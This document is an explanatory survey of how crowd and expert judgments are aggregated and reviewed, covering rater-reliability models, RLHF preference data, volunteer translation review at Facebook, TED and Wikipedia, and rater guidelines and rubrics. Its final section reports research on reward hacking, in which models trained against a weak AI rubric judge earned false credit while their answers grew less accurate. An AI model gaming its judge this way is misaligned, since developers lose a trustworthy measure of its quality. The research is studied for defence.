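A rater with β = 1 chooses A 88% of the time, compared with 73% for β = 0.5 and 50% for β = 0. A rater with β = −1 tends to pick the worse answer and chooses A only 12% of the time. The fitting procedure, much like Dawid and Skene's, alternates between estimating the rewards with the β values held fixed and estimating the β values with the rewards held fixed. A comparison from a rater with β near 0 barely affects the rewards, because that rater's choices have about the same probability whatever the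 rewards are.

Chen and colleagues published an older formula in 2013, which *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) describes as Crowd-BT. It assumes a different kind of unreliable rater. Its reliability term η is the probability that a rater follows the Bradley-Terry formula rather than reversing it. When one answer is six points better, a rater with η = 0.8 still chooses it only 80% of the time, while a rater with β = 0.5 chooses it 95% of the time. Real crowds surely contain both people who sometimes click without reading, whom η suits better, and people who read everything but have trouble with small differences, whom β suits better.

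Shejole and colleagues tested their version on about 250,000 judgments of which of two faces was older. It ordered 79.21% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain formula. The gain was tiny, but the dataset's organisers had already removed careless workers by checking their answers on pairs with large age gaps. When the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 44% of all workers, the plain formula became much less accurate and the methods with reliability terms held up best. A project that already screens its raters should therefore expect less from reliability terms. The experiment ranked fixed sets of items, and the researchers leave use in RLHF to future work.

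In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied Dawid and Skene's method to the MultiPref dataset and used the results to train language models. For each of the dataset's 227 raters, they estimated how often the person would choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie, depending on which of the three was correct. They dropped comparisons that were most probably ties and, among the rest, gave more weight in training to those on which reliable raters agreed more.

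An 8-billion-parameter model trained with direct preference optimisation had a win rate of 46.6% on a benchmark of difficult requests, up from 43.7% with ordinary majority labels. On a second benchmark, which corrects for answer length, its win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. However, another model's win rate on the difficult requests fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Besides using better knowledge of the raters, the new method trained on fewer doubtful comparisons, because the share of ties in MultiPref rose from 12% under ordinary voting to 29%. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of removing doubtful comparisons by training on majority labels without the comparisons about which raters had felt least confident. That alone raised the first win rate to 45.2%, about half of the improvement, but the second only to 36.1%. When they left out the reliability estimates and kept only the weighting by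 agreement, the win rates were 42.5% and 35.8%, which suggests that the estimates contributed something.

A second dataset, HelpSteer2, makes the explanation less certain. It doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated all the judgments listed first as one person's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. Most results improved here too. Huang and colleagues argue that scoring differs systematically across the six positions. But weighting a position in a list cannot single out a careless individual, and some of the benefit probably comes from removing disputed comparisons.

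Reliability estimates for individuals can also be very inaccurate. In MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a few raters scored below 0.4. These were mainly people who had judged only a handful of comparisons, so a developer who removed the lowest scorers would mostly remove newcomers.

A standard remedy is to pull uncertain estimates towards the average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does this for a slightly different problem. People who rate answers from 0 to 100 use the scale differently, and one person's 60 may be another's 80. Raj fits a line for each rater that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating, then blends it with the average line for all raters. The weight on the rater's own line is

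ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters really differ from one another and V is the uncertainty of this rater's estimate. Someone with few ratings has a large V and gets a line close to the average. If V equals τ², the two lines count equally.

For 1,394 participants in PRISM, a single average line predicted new ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points. Using a separate line for each participant without blending reduced the error to 23.7, and blending reduced it to 23.3, which is 8.6% below the average line's error. The reward model still picked the preferred answer of a pair 68.3% of the time, because the method stretches and shifts a rater's scores but almost never reverses their order. The correction can matter where training uses the size of a score, but it won't help a reward model that ranks answers wrongly.

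Another option is to predict reliability from a rater's personal characteristics. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the reliability term depend on characteristics such as age and gender, and estimate it together with the rewards. On PRISM, raters with better English had slightly higher estimated reliability. This approach needs little data on each person, but it gives someone's judgment less weight because of how similar people behaved. Raj's results suggest that it would also be imprecise. Of six characteristics, including age, education and fluency in English, only gender was clearly related to how individuals used the rating scale, and it explained about 2% of the variation.

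### When agreement passes for skill

The most serious risk is that these methods reward people for agreeing with one another. Suppose Jan and Olga are still each right 60% of the time, but they share a habit, such as preferring the longer translation, and agree on 80% of the pairs instead of 52%. Marta is still right 90% of the time and agrees with each of them on 58%. If the organiser fits one accuracy per person and assumes independent errors, the estimated accuracy is 89% for Jan and Olga and 60% for Marta.

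The method gets the three raters' reliability backwards. When Marta disagrees with the other two, she is right 84% of the time, but the method puts the probability at 2%. A majority vote would make the same wrong choices, but it would not attach such confidence to them or mark the best rater as the worst. An organiser who acted on these estimates might well dismiss Marta.

Facebook's design could have reduced the influence of the Polish volunteers who objected to capitalised adjectives. If most voters had picked up the English habit of capitalising them, a volunteer who wrote them correctly would have received down votes. Under the patent application's rule, those down votes would have reduced the weight of the volunteer's own votes, making the next correct translation even less likely to win.

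*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that common measures of data quality, such as Krippendorff's alpha, also encourage organisers to remove people who differ from the rest, because removing them raises agreement whether or not the labels improve. Coyne lists removing raters who give too many unexpected answers among the decisions that RLHF developers have to make, and observes that technical reports often explain such decisions only partly or not at all.

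The Urdu project was less exposed to this danger because its calibration feature compared workers with professional translations rather than with one another. A worker who disagreed with everyone else could still score well if their translations were close to the professional ones. For legal questions, developers could similarly have experienced lawyers judge a tenth of the comparisons, then weight the other raters by how well they agree with the lawyers. The lawyers may have habits of their own that affect the result, but the developers would at least have chosen the standard deliberately.

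Without such a standard, developers can check whether each rater's choices are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes showing people the same comparison again later, with different wording or with the answers in a different order, and giving those who change their minds less influence on the reward model. This would catch random clicking without penalising anyone for an unusual opinion. But it wouldn't expose Jan and Olga, since a person who always prefers the longer text is consistent. When raters are asked which of two poems they like better, one who consistently disagrees with the majority may not be making an error.

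## Review and editing by trusted contributors

Many translation projects let a few experienced contributors correct, approve or reject what everyone else writes, instead of weighting everyone's judgments. The projects adapted this arrangement from commercial translation.

### Translating, editing and proofreading

Translation companies usually translate, edit and then proofread a text. Chen sets out the steps under ISO 17100, the industry's process standard. The translator writes the translation and checks it. A second person must then compare it with the source text and correct it. If the client asks, a subject expert also reads the translation without the source text, and a proofreader goes through the final version. Finally, a manager confirms that the job meets the client's specifications.

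Kelly, Ray and DePalma describe the weaknesses of this sequence in *From crawling to sprinting*. People late in the process often know less about the job than those before them, so an editor who is less familiar with the subject than the translator may introduce errors instead of removing them. Everyone has to wait for the previous person to finish. By the time a client notices a wrong term, the translator may already have saved it in a database for reuse.

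Global Voices, a citizen journalism site, has volunteers translate and edit its articles with few safeguards. Anyone can apply to translate, without formal qualifications. Each language has a translation manager, usually self-appointed, who can make editors of volunteers with advanced skills or some experience on the site. Editors choose the waiting translations that interest them and either publish them or send them back. Nobody has to check the result. Chen's survey of the volunteers received replies from 141 translators and 16 people who both translated and edited. If that ratio is typical, the site has about nine translators for every editor, and an article that interests no editor could wait a long time.

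### Who may approve a translation

TED's training video *OTP Learning Series 02* explains the three roles that its volunteer subtitlers used to have: translator, reviewer and language coordinator. Anyone could start translating immediately. TED recommended that volunteers subtitle at least 90 minutes of talks before reviewing other people's work, so that they could first learn from comments on their own. Reviewers checked the language, subtitle length and reading speed, and discussed major changes with the translator. A language coordinator, whom TED chose for expertise and a record of helping others, gave final approval. In a later video, TED required volunteers to subtitle five talks before reviewing.

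Volunteers had 30 days for each task, so a talk could spend 90 days with its translator, reviewer and coordinator, plus the time it waited for someone to pick it up. TED has since removed the coordinator's step. According to TED's *Learning the basics*, subtitles now go online as soon as they pass review. Language supervisors, the highest current role, can still withdraw approval or correct subtitles afterwards. A qualified reviewer can hold up to five reviews at once.

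Work still queues up at the review stage. TED's *Community resources* warns that there is no set timeline for reviews and suggests posting a call for help in a Facebook group. Recruiting more translators can't solve this. If ten volunteers each finish one talk a month and the only reviewer in their language can check six, the queue grows by four talks a month, and an eleventh translator makes it grow by five. To ease the shortage of reviewers, TED lets volunteers in smaller language communities recommend one another for promotion. It also tells reviewers to send back subtitles with too many mistakes instead of correcting everything, and to point out the recurring mistakes and give an example correction.

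Open-source projects often let anyone suggest a translation but allow only a few people to approve it. In Pontoon, the tool that volunteers use to translate Mozilla's Firefox browser, a newcomer's wording remains a suggestion until someone with translator rights for that language accepts it. The managers of each language team grant these rights, so a newcomer needs to convince people who have seen their suggestions. If the active translators leave, newcomers can still make suggestions, but these stay in the review queue and don't reach the browser. In Fedora, a version of Linux, each language has a coordinator whose duties include approving new translators. Fedora's *Language Coordinator* suggests appointing two coordinators per language, so that someone always responds.

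Launchpad, the site where volunteers translate Ubuntu, a version of Linux, lets each project choose its own rules. Under the "structured" setting, only the appointed team for a language can approve translations, and everyone else can make suggestions. But if a language has no team, anyone can edit its translations directly. This keeps suggestions from piling up with nobody to approve them, but it removes the approval step where qualified people are scarcest.

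Facebook had volunteers translate and vote, but hired professionals for the final check. Ghassan Haddad told Computerwoche that the top community translators first verified each fully released language, and that professionals from a translation company then checked it. Volunteers could rise within the community, and Kelly and colleagues report that a public leader board showed how many winning words and phrases each had submitted and how many votes they had received. Volunteers could not be promoted to the professional tier, because Facebook filled it through contracts.

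Checking Facebook's German, French and Spanish translations took a couple of weeks, at least as long as the volunteers had needed to produce them, so checking became the bottleneck. Facebook varied the amount of checking according to the language's importance and complexity and the number of volunteers.

*A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website*, written by a Facebook employee, reports that Facebook spent much of what it saved through free translation on professional agencies, which checked most of the volunteers' work. Kelly and colleagues report that Facebook saved little or nothing overall, mainly because it invested heavily in technology. They add that paid professionals translated more than half of the content in the languages Facebook fully supported. In both accounts, the savings came from other sources, including automation and languages that received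 no professional check. Kelly and colleagues write that cutting costs was not one of Facebook's goals, but the employee's paper lists cost among the main reasons for the design, along with quality, reach and speed, and Facebook did get its translations much faster.

### What a second edit adds

*Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) measured how editing by a second professional affects the quality of a translation. The study used professional translations and the output of two machine translation systems, one top-ranked and one middling. Expert raters marked the errors in each translation before and after editing. The scores below are error counts per passage, weighted by severity, so lower is better.

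| Starting text | Unedited | Edited by a person | Edited by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, professional | 3.79 | 3.53 | 2.76 |
| English to German, top machine system | 3.30 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| English to German, middling machine system | 6.45 | 3.83 | 4.02 |
| Chinese to English, professional | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| Chinese to English, top machine system | 2.22 | 1.87 | 1.94 |
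| Chinese to English, middling machine system | 3.98 | 2.23 | 2.45 |

Editing by a second person improved the professional translations by only 7% in each language pair, although Liu and colleagues estimate that it adds 60% to the cost. When another professional edited the text again, the German score rose slightly to 3.70 and the Chinese-English score fell to 1.82. The same kind of edit removed more than 40% of the weighted errors from the machine translations of middling quality.

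How much an editor changes depends only partly on the quality of the text. The top machine system's German translations scored better than the professional ones, yet human editors changed 68% of the system's passages and 35% of the professionals'. Liu and colleagues suggest that editors overlook errors in human translations because the patterns are familiar to them. The language model, by contrast, improved the professional German translations by 27% and made the top system's slightly worse. Reviewers seem to find more errors when their habits differ from the writer's, for much the same reason that independent voters are more useful than voters who share a habit.

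Reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose a reviewer corrects 70% of the wrong sentences but spoils 10% of the right ones. If 80% of the sentences are right to begin with, the share afterwards is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86

If 95% of the sentences are right to begin with, the same reviewer lowers that share to 89%. The reviewer makes the translation worse whenever more than 87.5% are right at the start. As its contributors improve, a project should therefore either choose its reviewers more strictly or send them only the doubtful sentences.

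There is less evidence on volunteer editors. Chen compared 20 drafts of Global Voices articles in Chinese with the published versions and found about 650 revisions. Of those that fitted a standard classification, 79% concerned language and style, while 21% corrected mistranslations or restored omitted text. Editors therefore made roughly six corrections of meaning per article. But the drafts came from university students, and Chen picked ones with many revisions. Chen also counted only the changes editors made, not the errors they missed or introduced, so the study cannot give error rates before and after review.

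Malaczkov's *Subtitle revision in translator training* uses a classification that separates compulsory corrections from optional improvements, changes that merely reflect the reviser's taste, and defective revisions, which leave an error in place or add a new one. Malaczkov also discusses a way of marking revisions that puts necessary corrections in the text and optional ones in comments, so the translator can see which changes are open to discussion.

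### Pairing weak translators with editors

The workers in the Urdu project were not professionals, so editing could improve their translations more. *Are Two Heads Better than One?* examined the pairings of translators and editors in that project's data. Three workers translated each sentence, and three English speakers edited each translation, which gave twelve versions including the unedited ones.

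In one example, a translator wrote that pamphlets had been "read in the announcements in all the mosques". The editor, who knew no Urdu, changed this to say that someone had read the pamphlet over the mosques' loudspeakers. Loudspeakers also appear in the professional translation, so the guess was right, but a wrong guess would have read just as smoothly.

The researchers measured how many changes it would take to turn each version into the professional translations, then grouped the editors by how much they reduced this number on average. Of five groups, the two weakest made translations less like the professional ones, the middle group made little difference, and the two strongest improved them. The strongest editors improved translations of every quality but helped poor ones most. This measure penalises good edits that use different words from the professional translations, so some of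 the "weak" editors may have been better than they looked.

A project therefore needs to find good pairs. The paper finds them with a ranking method that scores sentences and pairs together. A sentence scores well if it resembles other highly rated versions and comes from a highly rated pair. A pair scores well if it shares a member with other good pairs and has produced good sentences. The program starts with equal scores and recalculates them until they settle. Similarity between sentences counts nine times as much as the pair's score.

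Choosing a translation at random gave a BLEU score of 30.52. The ranking method reached 38.88 with unedited translations and 41.43 with edited ones included, while professionals scored 42.51. It closed about 70% of the gap without editing and 91% with it. (The researchers dropped nearly 100 empty sentences, so these scores are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones.)

Editing may not explain all of the improvement in the last step. A version of the ranking without the links between sentences and pairs also scored 38.88. The paper does not make entirely clear whether that version included the edited sentences. If it did, the edits did not help until the program estimated which pairs were reliable. The researchers also used the professional translations to choose how much weight to give the pairs, which probably inflates the result a little.

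Paid editors can be lazy or overzealous. *Are Two Heads Better than One?* describes a remedy that Bernstein and colleagues published in 2010, designed for a word processor that gives editing tasks to crowd workers. Some workers mark passages that need correcting, others propose corrections for the passages that several people marked, and a third group checks the proposals. Overzealous editors can then change only what other people found faulty.

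*TransDoop* (Kunchukuttan, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2013) divided translation in a similar way. One group of workers translated short phrases, another rated the results, and a third combined the accepted phrases into sentences. Gold items showed which raters were paying attention, and rejected phrases went back for another attempt. For court texts translated from English into Hindi, the similarity to an expert translation was 0.30 without quality control, 0.388 with checks on whole sentences, and 0.436 when the work was divided into phrases. A second expert's translation scored 0.49. Each test had only 15 sentences, so the ranking of the methods is more believable than the size of the differences.

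### Languages without qualified reviewers

Facebook saved money partly because no professionals checked the translations into what it called unsupported languages. Welsh was the first of these, and *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* predicted many more. Haddad said that volunteers translated Welsh as fast as the more popular languages. Neither source gives figures for translation quality, so Facebook's experience shows that a community can finish a translation without professional reviewers, but not how good that translation is.

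Wikipedia's edition in Scots, a language related to English, is a clearer warning. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written a large share of it. The teenager, who was also an administrator of the site, had started at 12 and created more than 20,000 articles, many of them essentially English with Scots words or spellings substituted. He apparently meant well, and his work stayed up for years because too few Scots speakers were reading and correcting it. Rewarding people for how much they contribute is risky in such a community because nobody in it may be able to judge the quality of their work.

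Machine translation has made this kind of mistake much easier to make. In 2025 the volunteer who ran the Greenlandic Wikipedia asked for its closure because people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of its articles, often with machine translation. The committee responsible for Wikipedia's language editions agreed. Developers train translation systems and language models on Wikipedia, so errors in a small edition can reappear in the output of later systems.

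Small communities can still review translations if they have a few competent speakers. *Expanding FLORES+ Benchmark for more Low-Resource Settings* (2024) had two people translate test sentences into Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, and then edit each other's work. One mostly found mistakes in grammar, spelling and punctuation, while the other mostly found inconsistent terms. For Nko, a written standard for several West African languages, *Machine Translation for Nko* (2023) passed each sentence to several translators in turn. They worked from different source languages and reported that this helped them find mistakes. The English word "state", for instance, needs one Nko word for a country and another for a condition. The benefit they reported is an opinion, not a measurement, but it fits the finding that reviewers should differ from the writer.

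A project that can't review everything can at least label what nobody has reviewed. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of AI models' common sense, got a second review for 126 of its 136 language varieties, and a marker in the data identifies the other ten. After the second review, 22 Malayalam questions that made no sense were replaced. Without that review, developers would have counted a model's failure to answer them as a lack of common sense.

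### Reviewing human feedback on AI

The Aya project, which the AI company Cohere's research lab published in 2024, applied peer review to the examples used to train chatbots. About 3,000 volunteers produced some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages. They wrote new ones, edited existing ones and rated each other's contributions. Contributors could edit without first earning promotion, so Aya avoided TED's shortage of reviewers. But the quality of an edit depended on who made it, and some languages had far fewer volunteers than others.

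Commercial suppliers of human feedback also use reviewers. On the Mercor project mentioned earlier, workers reviewed rubrics that others had spent hours writing. Kelly and colleagues' warning about editors applies here. If a lawyer writes a rubric and the reviewer knows less law, the reviewer can correct its format but may damage its content.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) measured what a second review adds when people judge text instead of writing it. Professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of news. A translator then received a set of existing marks, either their own, another translator's or an AI system's, and could delete, change or add to them. The translators were not told whose marks they had received.

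When the translators reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted between a fifth and a quarter of them and added new ones equal to more than half the original number, so the total rose by about a third. But people who reviewed their own marks also ended up with more, by about 19% for Chinese to English and 31% for English to German. Much of the benefit of a second person apparently comes from checking the marks again, which any project can do without appointing reviewers.

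Review also made judgments more consistent. For English to German, two people who had each marked errors once agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, in about 57% of cases. After both sets of marks had been reviewed, agreement rose to about 65%. No one worked on both sets, so reviewers deferring to the marks in front of them would not alone explain the increase.

Some reviewers did defer to the marks they were shown. Riley and colleagues planted false marks that labelled words as major errors, though none of three earlier raters had found a mistake in them. The translators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few translators account for much of this, since the medians were only 9% and 14%, and one translator accepted 79%. Planted marks would therefore make good gold items for identifying reviewers who approve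 whatever they see.

Error marks from AI systems proved useful despite this risk. The systems found far fewer errors than people did, but translators who started from the systems' marks added many more. Compared with translators who started from scratch, they took 2% to 12% less time, and their final judgments were mostly closer to the reviewed human judgments. All of the translators were professionals, but less experienced raters may be more inclined to trust the AI's marks.

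Developers similarly use models to help people judge chatbots. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, people who could read a model's critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code written by ChatGPT. For naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. People working with the model found about as many bugs as the model did alone, but reported fewer imaginary ones. The human reviewers helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which a reviewer who defers to the model would not do.

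Models can differ widely in how many errors they find in the same text. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) had seven models look for remaining errors in 4,031 German passages that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already corrected. Two of the models flagged 5% of the passages, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself flagged 32%. According to the paper, the stricter models were probably reporting minor or stylistic points. A developer who sends every flagged passage to a person could need about six times as many reviewers with one model as with another. It helps to consider what an error affects. The native speakers who reviewed *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in Southeast Asian languages, had a separate category for translations that changed the meaning or a command in a way that could affect the task.

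Reviewers of a translation have to see it, but a second rater in a preference comparison doesn't need to see the first rater's choice. Developers can collect two judgments separately and send only the disagreements to a specialist. If two independent raters are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of the comparisons. A specialist who is right 95% of the time then decides the remaining 32%, and overall accuracy is

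0.64 + 0.32 × 0.95 = 0.944

Having a specialist judge only the comparisons on which two raters disagree is almost as accurate as having the specialist judge everything, and it takes a third of the specialist's time. The specialist never sees the 4% of comparisons on which both raters make the same mistake, and this share grows if the raters have habits in common. Also sending the specialist a random sample of the comparisons on which the raters agree would provide an estimate of that share.

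## Keeping many contributors to one standard

Reviewers who check one string or one article at a time can miss faults that only appear when someone uses the whole product. Suppose Facebook's settings page is called "Configuración" in the Spanish menu, "Ajustes" in a help text and "Preferencias" in an error message. All three are good translations of "settings", but a user who looks for "Ajustes" in the menu won't find it. Jiménez-Crespo notes that translation scholars consider inconsistent terms across a website a more serious fault than a typing error in one string.

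Voting once on how to translate a word keeps it more consistent than voting on each string that contains it. Suppose 80% of volunteers prefer "Configuración" for "Settings" and the rest prefer "Ajustes". If ten different volunteers each translate a string containing the word, all ten strings will match only 11% of the time. Holding a five-person vote on each string raises this to 55%. A single vote on the word would make all ten strings match, even if the less popular translation won.

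### Glossaries, style guides and warnings

Facebook used a glossary to keep volunteers to one standard. They had to vote on its terms before they could translate phrases on the site's pages. Each entry in the Spanish glossary had the English term, its translation and a short definition. A poor choice of term spreads to every phrase that contains it, so glossary votes deserve more care than others. Volunteers could still ignore the agreed terms, and some members of the Irish group kept submitting alternatives.

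A style guide can settle matters of form that a glossary doesn't. Jiménez-Crespo found in earlier research that American websites translated into Spanish often use imperatives in their menus, such as "Sube una foto", where Spanish websites prefer infinitives, such as "Subir una foto". Both are correct, so separate votes could easily produce a menu that mixes them, but one rule in a style guide prevents this. Facebook gave its volunteers a brief style guide, and they could discuss what it left open in the forum. Chilean volunteers, for example, discussed which slang and idioms suited the site.

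The context notes on some strings helped prevent misunderstandings. The note for "memorize profile" explained that the string was an option for selecting a label on a contact form. Without it, a translator might have thought the phrase meant learning a profile by heart.

The translation dialog also showed existing translations of similar phrases. *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* explains that this saved volunteers work and encouraged consistency. But it could also lead them to copy an earlier mistake.

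When a volunteer submitted a translation, the software checked it for a few mechanical faults. *A Case Study in Community-Driven Translation of a Fast-Changing Website* gives the example of "Click here:" translated as "¡Haga clic aquí!", with exclamation marks in place of the colon. The software also warned volunteers who left out a glossary term, for instance by translating a sentence about a friend's profile without the agreed word for "friend".

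The second check is hard to program because many languages change the endings of words. If the Polish glossary has "zdjęcie" for "photo", a simple search will not find it in a correct sentence that uses "zdjęć", the form for "of photos". Facebook described three possible solutions. The software could reduce both the glossary term and the translation to basic word forms before comparing them, or it could search for every form of the term. It could also apply the language's sound rules to the term's stem to derive its possible forms. Facebook considered this last option more efficient, but someone would have to supply the rules for each language, or a program would have to infer them. None of these checks shows whether a sentence that contains the right term is otherwise correct.

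### Splitting one string into several

Hebrew volunteers had the same problem with gender as the Polish volunteers who translated "Posted a photo". In Hebrew, "{name} wrote on your wall" needs the verb "katav" if the person is a man and "katva" if she is a woman. Facebook's software divided such strings in four steps:

1. A volunteer reports that the verb depends on the gender of the person named.
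2. The software replaces the single string with three, for a man, a woman and a person of unspecified gender.
3. Volunteers propose translations for each case and vote on them separately.
4. When someone opens the page, the software looks up the gender of the person named and displays the matching version.

The same method works for numbers. Arabic has different forms for one hour, two hours and several hours, so volunteers could translate "{number} hours ago" once for each case. But splitting can create a lot of work. If a sentence mentions two people and the wording depends on the gender of both, three cases for each person make nine versions to translate.

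When a change follows a fixed rule, the software can make it automatically. The Turkish ending for "of" depends on the sounds in the name before it, so "Malmö" becomes "Malmö'nün" and "Barış" becomes "Barış'ın". Volunteers wrote one general form of the ending, and the software adjusted it for each name.

Before the split, a vote on the Hebrew string might have ended with 50 people for "katav" and 50 for "katva" because some voters had a man in mind and others a woman. All 100 might agree once the software asked about men and women separately. An organiser who looked only at the figures would wrongly conclude that the voters were careless or that the string was very difficult. Collecting more votes on the original string would not have helped, and neither would weighting the voters by reliability.

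Preference comparisons can have the same fault. Suppose half the raters prefer a short answer to the tenant's question about a rental contract because they imagine someone who wants to know when the rent is due, and the other half prefer a long answer because they imagine someone preparing for court. Stating the tenant's purpose, or asking about each purpose separately, would probably remove much of the disagreement. Facebook's volunteers could report missing information, but a rater who can only click on A or B cannot.

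### How consistent the translations were

There is little evidence on whether these tools worked. Facebook's accounts don't report how often volunteers used the agreed terms or how many mistakes the warnings prevented, and measurements of consistent terminology in other crowdsourced translations are hard to find. Gigliotti (2017), in *The Quality of Mercy*, found the quality of three sets of volunteer translations for non-profit organisations generally poor, but this finding is about overall quality, not consistent terminology.

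In the nearest measurement, *Software localisation to help terminological accuracy*, Gonçalves and Gonçalves (2023) compared the Portuguese toolbars of two free word processors, OpenOffice Writer and LibreOffice Writer. Of the 234 terms that appeared in both programs, 202 (86%) had the same or nearly the same translation. They suggest that some of the mismatches come from differences between European and Brazilian Portuguese. The study doesn't establish whether volunteers translated the programs or whether each program is consistent within itself. LibreOffice also began as a copy of OpenOffice, so it may have inherited many of the matching terms.

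Professionals don't achieve perfect consistency either. They often use a translation memory, a database that stores translated sentences and suggests them when the same text recurs. Moorkens (2011), in *Translation Memories guarantee consistency*, examined four databases from two companies and found that 4.6% to 6.3% of the entries with repeated source text had inconsistent translations. Nouns varied most often. In one Japanese database, the translation of "layer" switched 41 times between a borrowed English word and a native one. The databases also preserved such inconsistencies and showed them to later translators. Facebook's display of similar phrases carries the same risk.

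Merkel (1996) surveyed 13 professional translators and several managers, who overwhelmingly preferred consistent translations. The translators hesitated only when the same words appeared in very different places, such as a heading and a table cell. A count of different translations for the same English text will therefore include some that a good translator made on purpose.

### Written standards for raters

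Developers who collect human feedback on AI also write guidelines, which vary in how much they leave to the rater's judgment. According to Coyne, OpenAI's researchers wrote instructions for the raters who helped train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Raters on an earlier project received about 100 example comparisons along with their instructions. Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, while DeepMind's asked raters whether an answer broke specific rules, such as one against giving financial advice.

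Coyne argues that many instructions don't specify whose standard the rater should apply. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater could judge this by company policy, another by what most people would accept, and a third by personal opinion. Asking which answer best fits company policy, or whether most people would find an answer offensive, would remove the ambiguity. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain the low agreement in much RLHF work, which is plausible but untested. The guidance for volunteer translators at Global Voices had a similar gap. Chen found that none of the site's guides specified the quality a finished translation should have.

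Organisers can find such gaps with a calibration round, in which several raters judge the same small batch separately and then compare their answers. The organisers then clarify the guidelines wherever the raters read them differently. This resembles the Hebrew volunteer's report about the verb, except that the organisers have to look for the problem.

AI companies also publish general statements of how their models should behave, such as the constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026. In a training method called constitutional AI, a model applies such principles to outputs in place of human raters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution as a general standard and a rubric as its version for one prompt. For example, a principle about being honest when uncertain might become a requirement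 that the answer to the tenant mention that notice periods differ between countries. People who accept the principle can still disagree about how to turn it into a rubric.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to write rubrics. Two people separately wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing any answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they liked. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping what both writers considered essential. Each criterion could contain only one requirement. The writers also had to include requirements the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

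### Whether detailed instructions raise agreement

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how instructions affect labelling. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, changing only the instructions between groups.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
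|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not help. Raters who received it also tended to disagree about the same posts as raters who gave their opinions, which suggests that they fell back on their own views. Telling raters to follow a standard is apparently not enough if the standard does not settle the difficult cases. Facebook's volunteers had a brief style guide, but a whistleblower revealed in 2021 that the company's guidelines for moderators, who have to make uniform decisions about posts, ran to 300 pages.

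*Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) compared annotations that people made under different instructions and found that vague instructions led to highly variable results, even when people also saw example annotations. This is a reason to doubt that sample comparisons can replace a written explanation of what makes one answer better.

The large gain from detailed guidelines comes from one experiment on hate speech, and judging a chatbot's long answers involves more considerations. High agreement also doesn't prove that the guidelines are right, because 20 people can consistently apply a bad rule. Röttger and colleagues recommend detailed guidelines for teaching a model one particular standard. For learning what different people believe, they recommend encouraging personal opinions, in which case low agreement isn't a sign of poor work.

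When raters disagree, organisers often cannot tell which part of the guidelines caused the disagreement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they used for each decision, and proposes that they do so. It also warns that raters who must report both a guideline and a label may choose the label first and then look for a guideline to justify it.

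### High rubric scores and poor answers

A rubric can make raters consistent and still lead them to the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues had two experienced raters judge 100 pairs of answers, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics from Google's Gemini model. The raters chose the better answer 92% of the time with the human rubrics but only 61% with Gemini's, when guessing would have given 50%. The pairs were difficult, and in many of them the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The raters did not judge the pairs without a rubric, so the experiment can't show whether Gemini's rubrics made them less accurate than they would have been on their own.

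A checklist can reverse a judgment. In one case from the benchmark, a user asked for fetishistic content about a real person. The human rubric required a refusal, but a model's rubric gave credit for including the details the user wanted, so the answer that complied beat the one that refused.

Most other evidence on this problem comes from AI judges, which apply rubrics during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three leading AI models check the results. With a weak judge in training, many of the gains were false. By the end, all three checkers rejected 65% of the medical criteria that the judge had newly credited to the trained model, up from 39% early on. A stronger judge kept this share between 15% and 21%. Even with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric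 preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

This happens partly because of how a rubric adds up its points. Suppose a rubric for a question about a sick baby has ten criteria worth one point each, and one of them is telling the parents to seek urgent care. An answer that meets every criterion except that one scores 9, while an answer that meets that one and six others scores 7, even though the second answer might save the baby's life.

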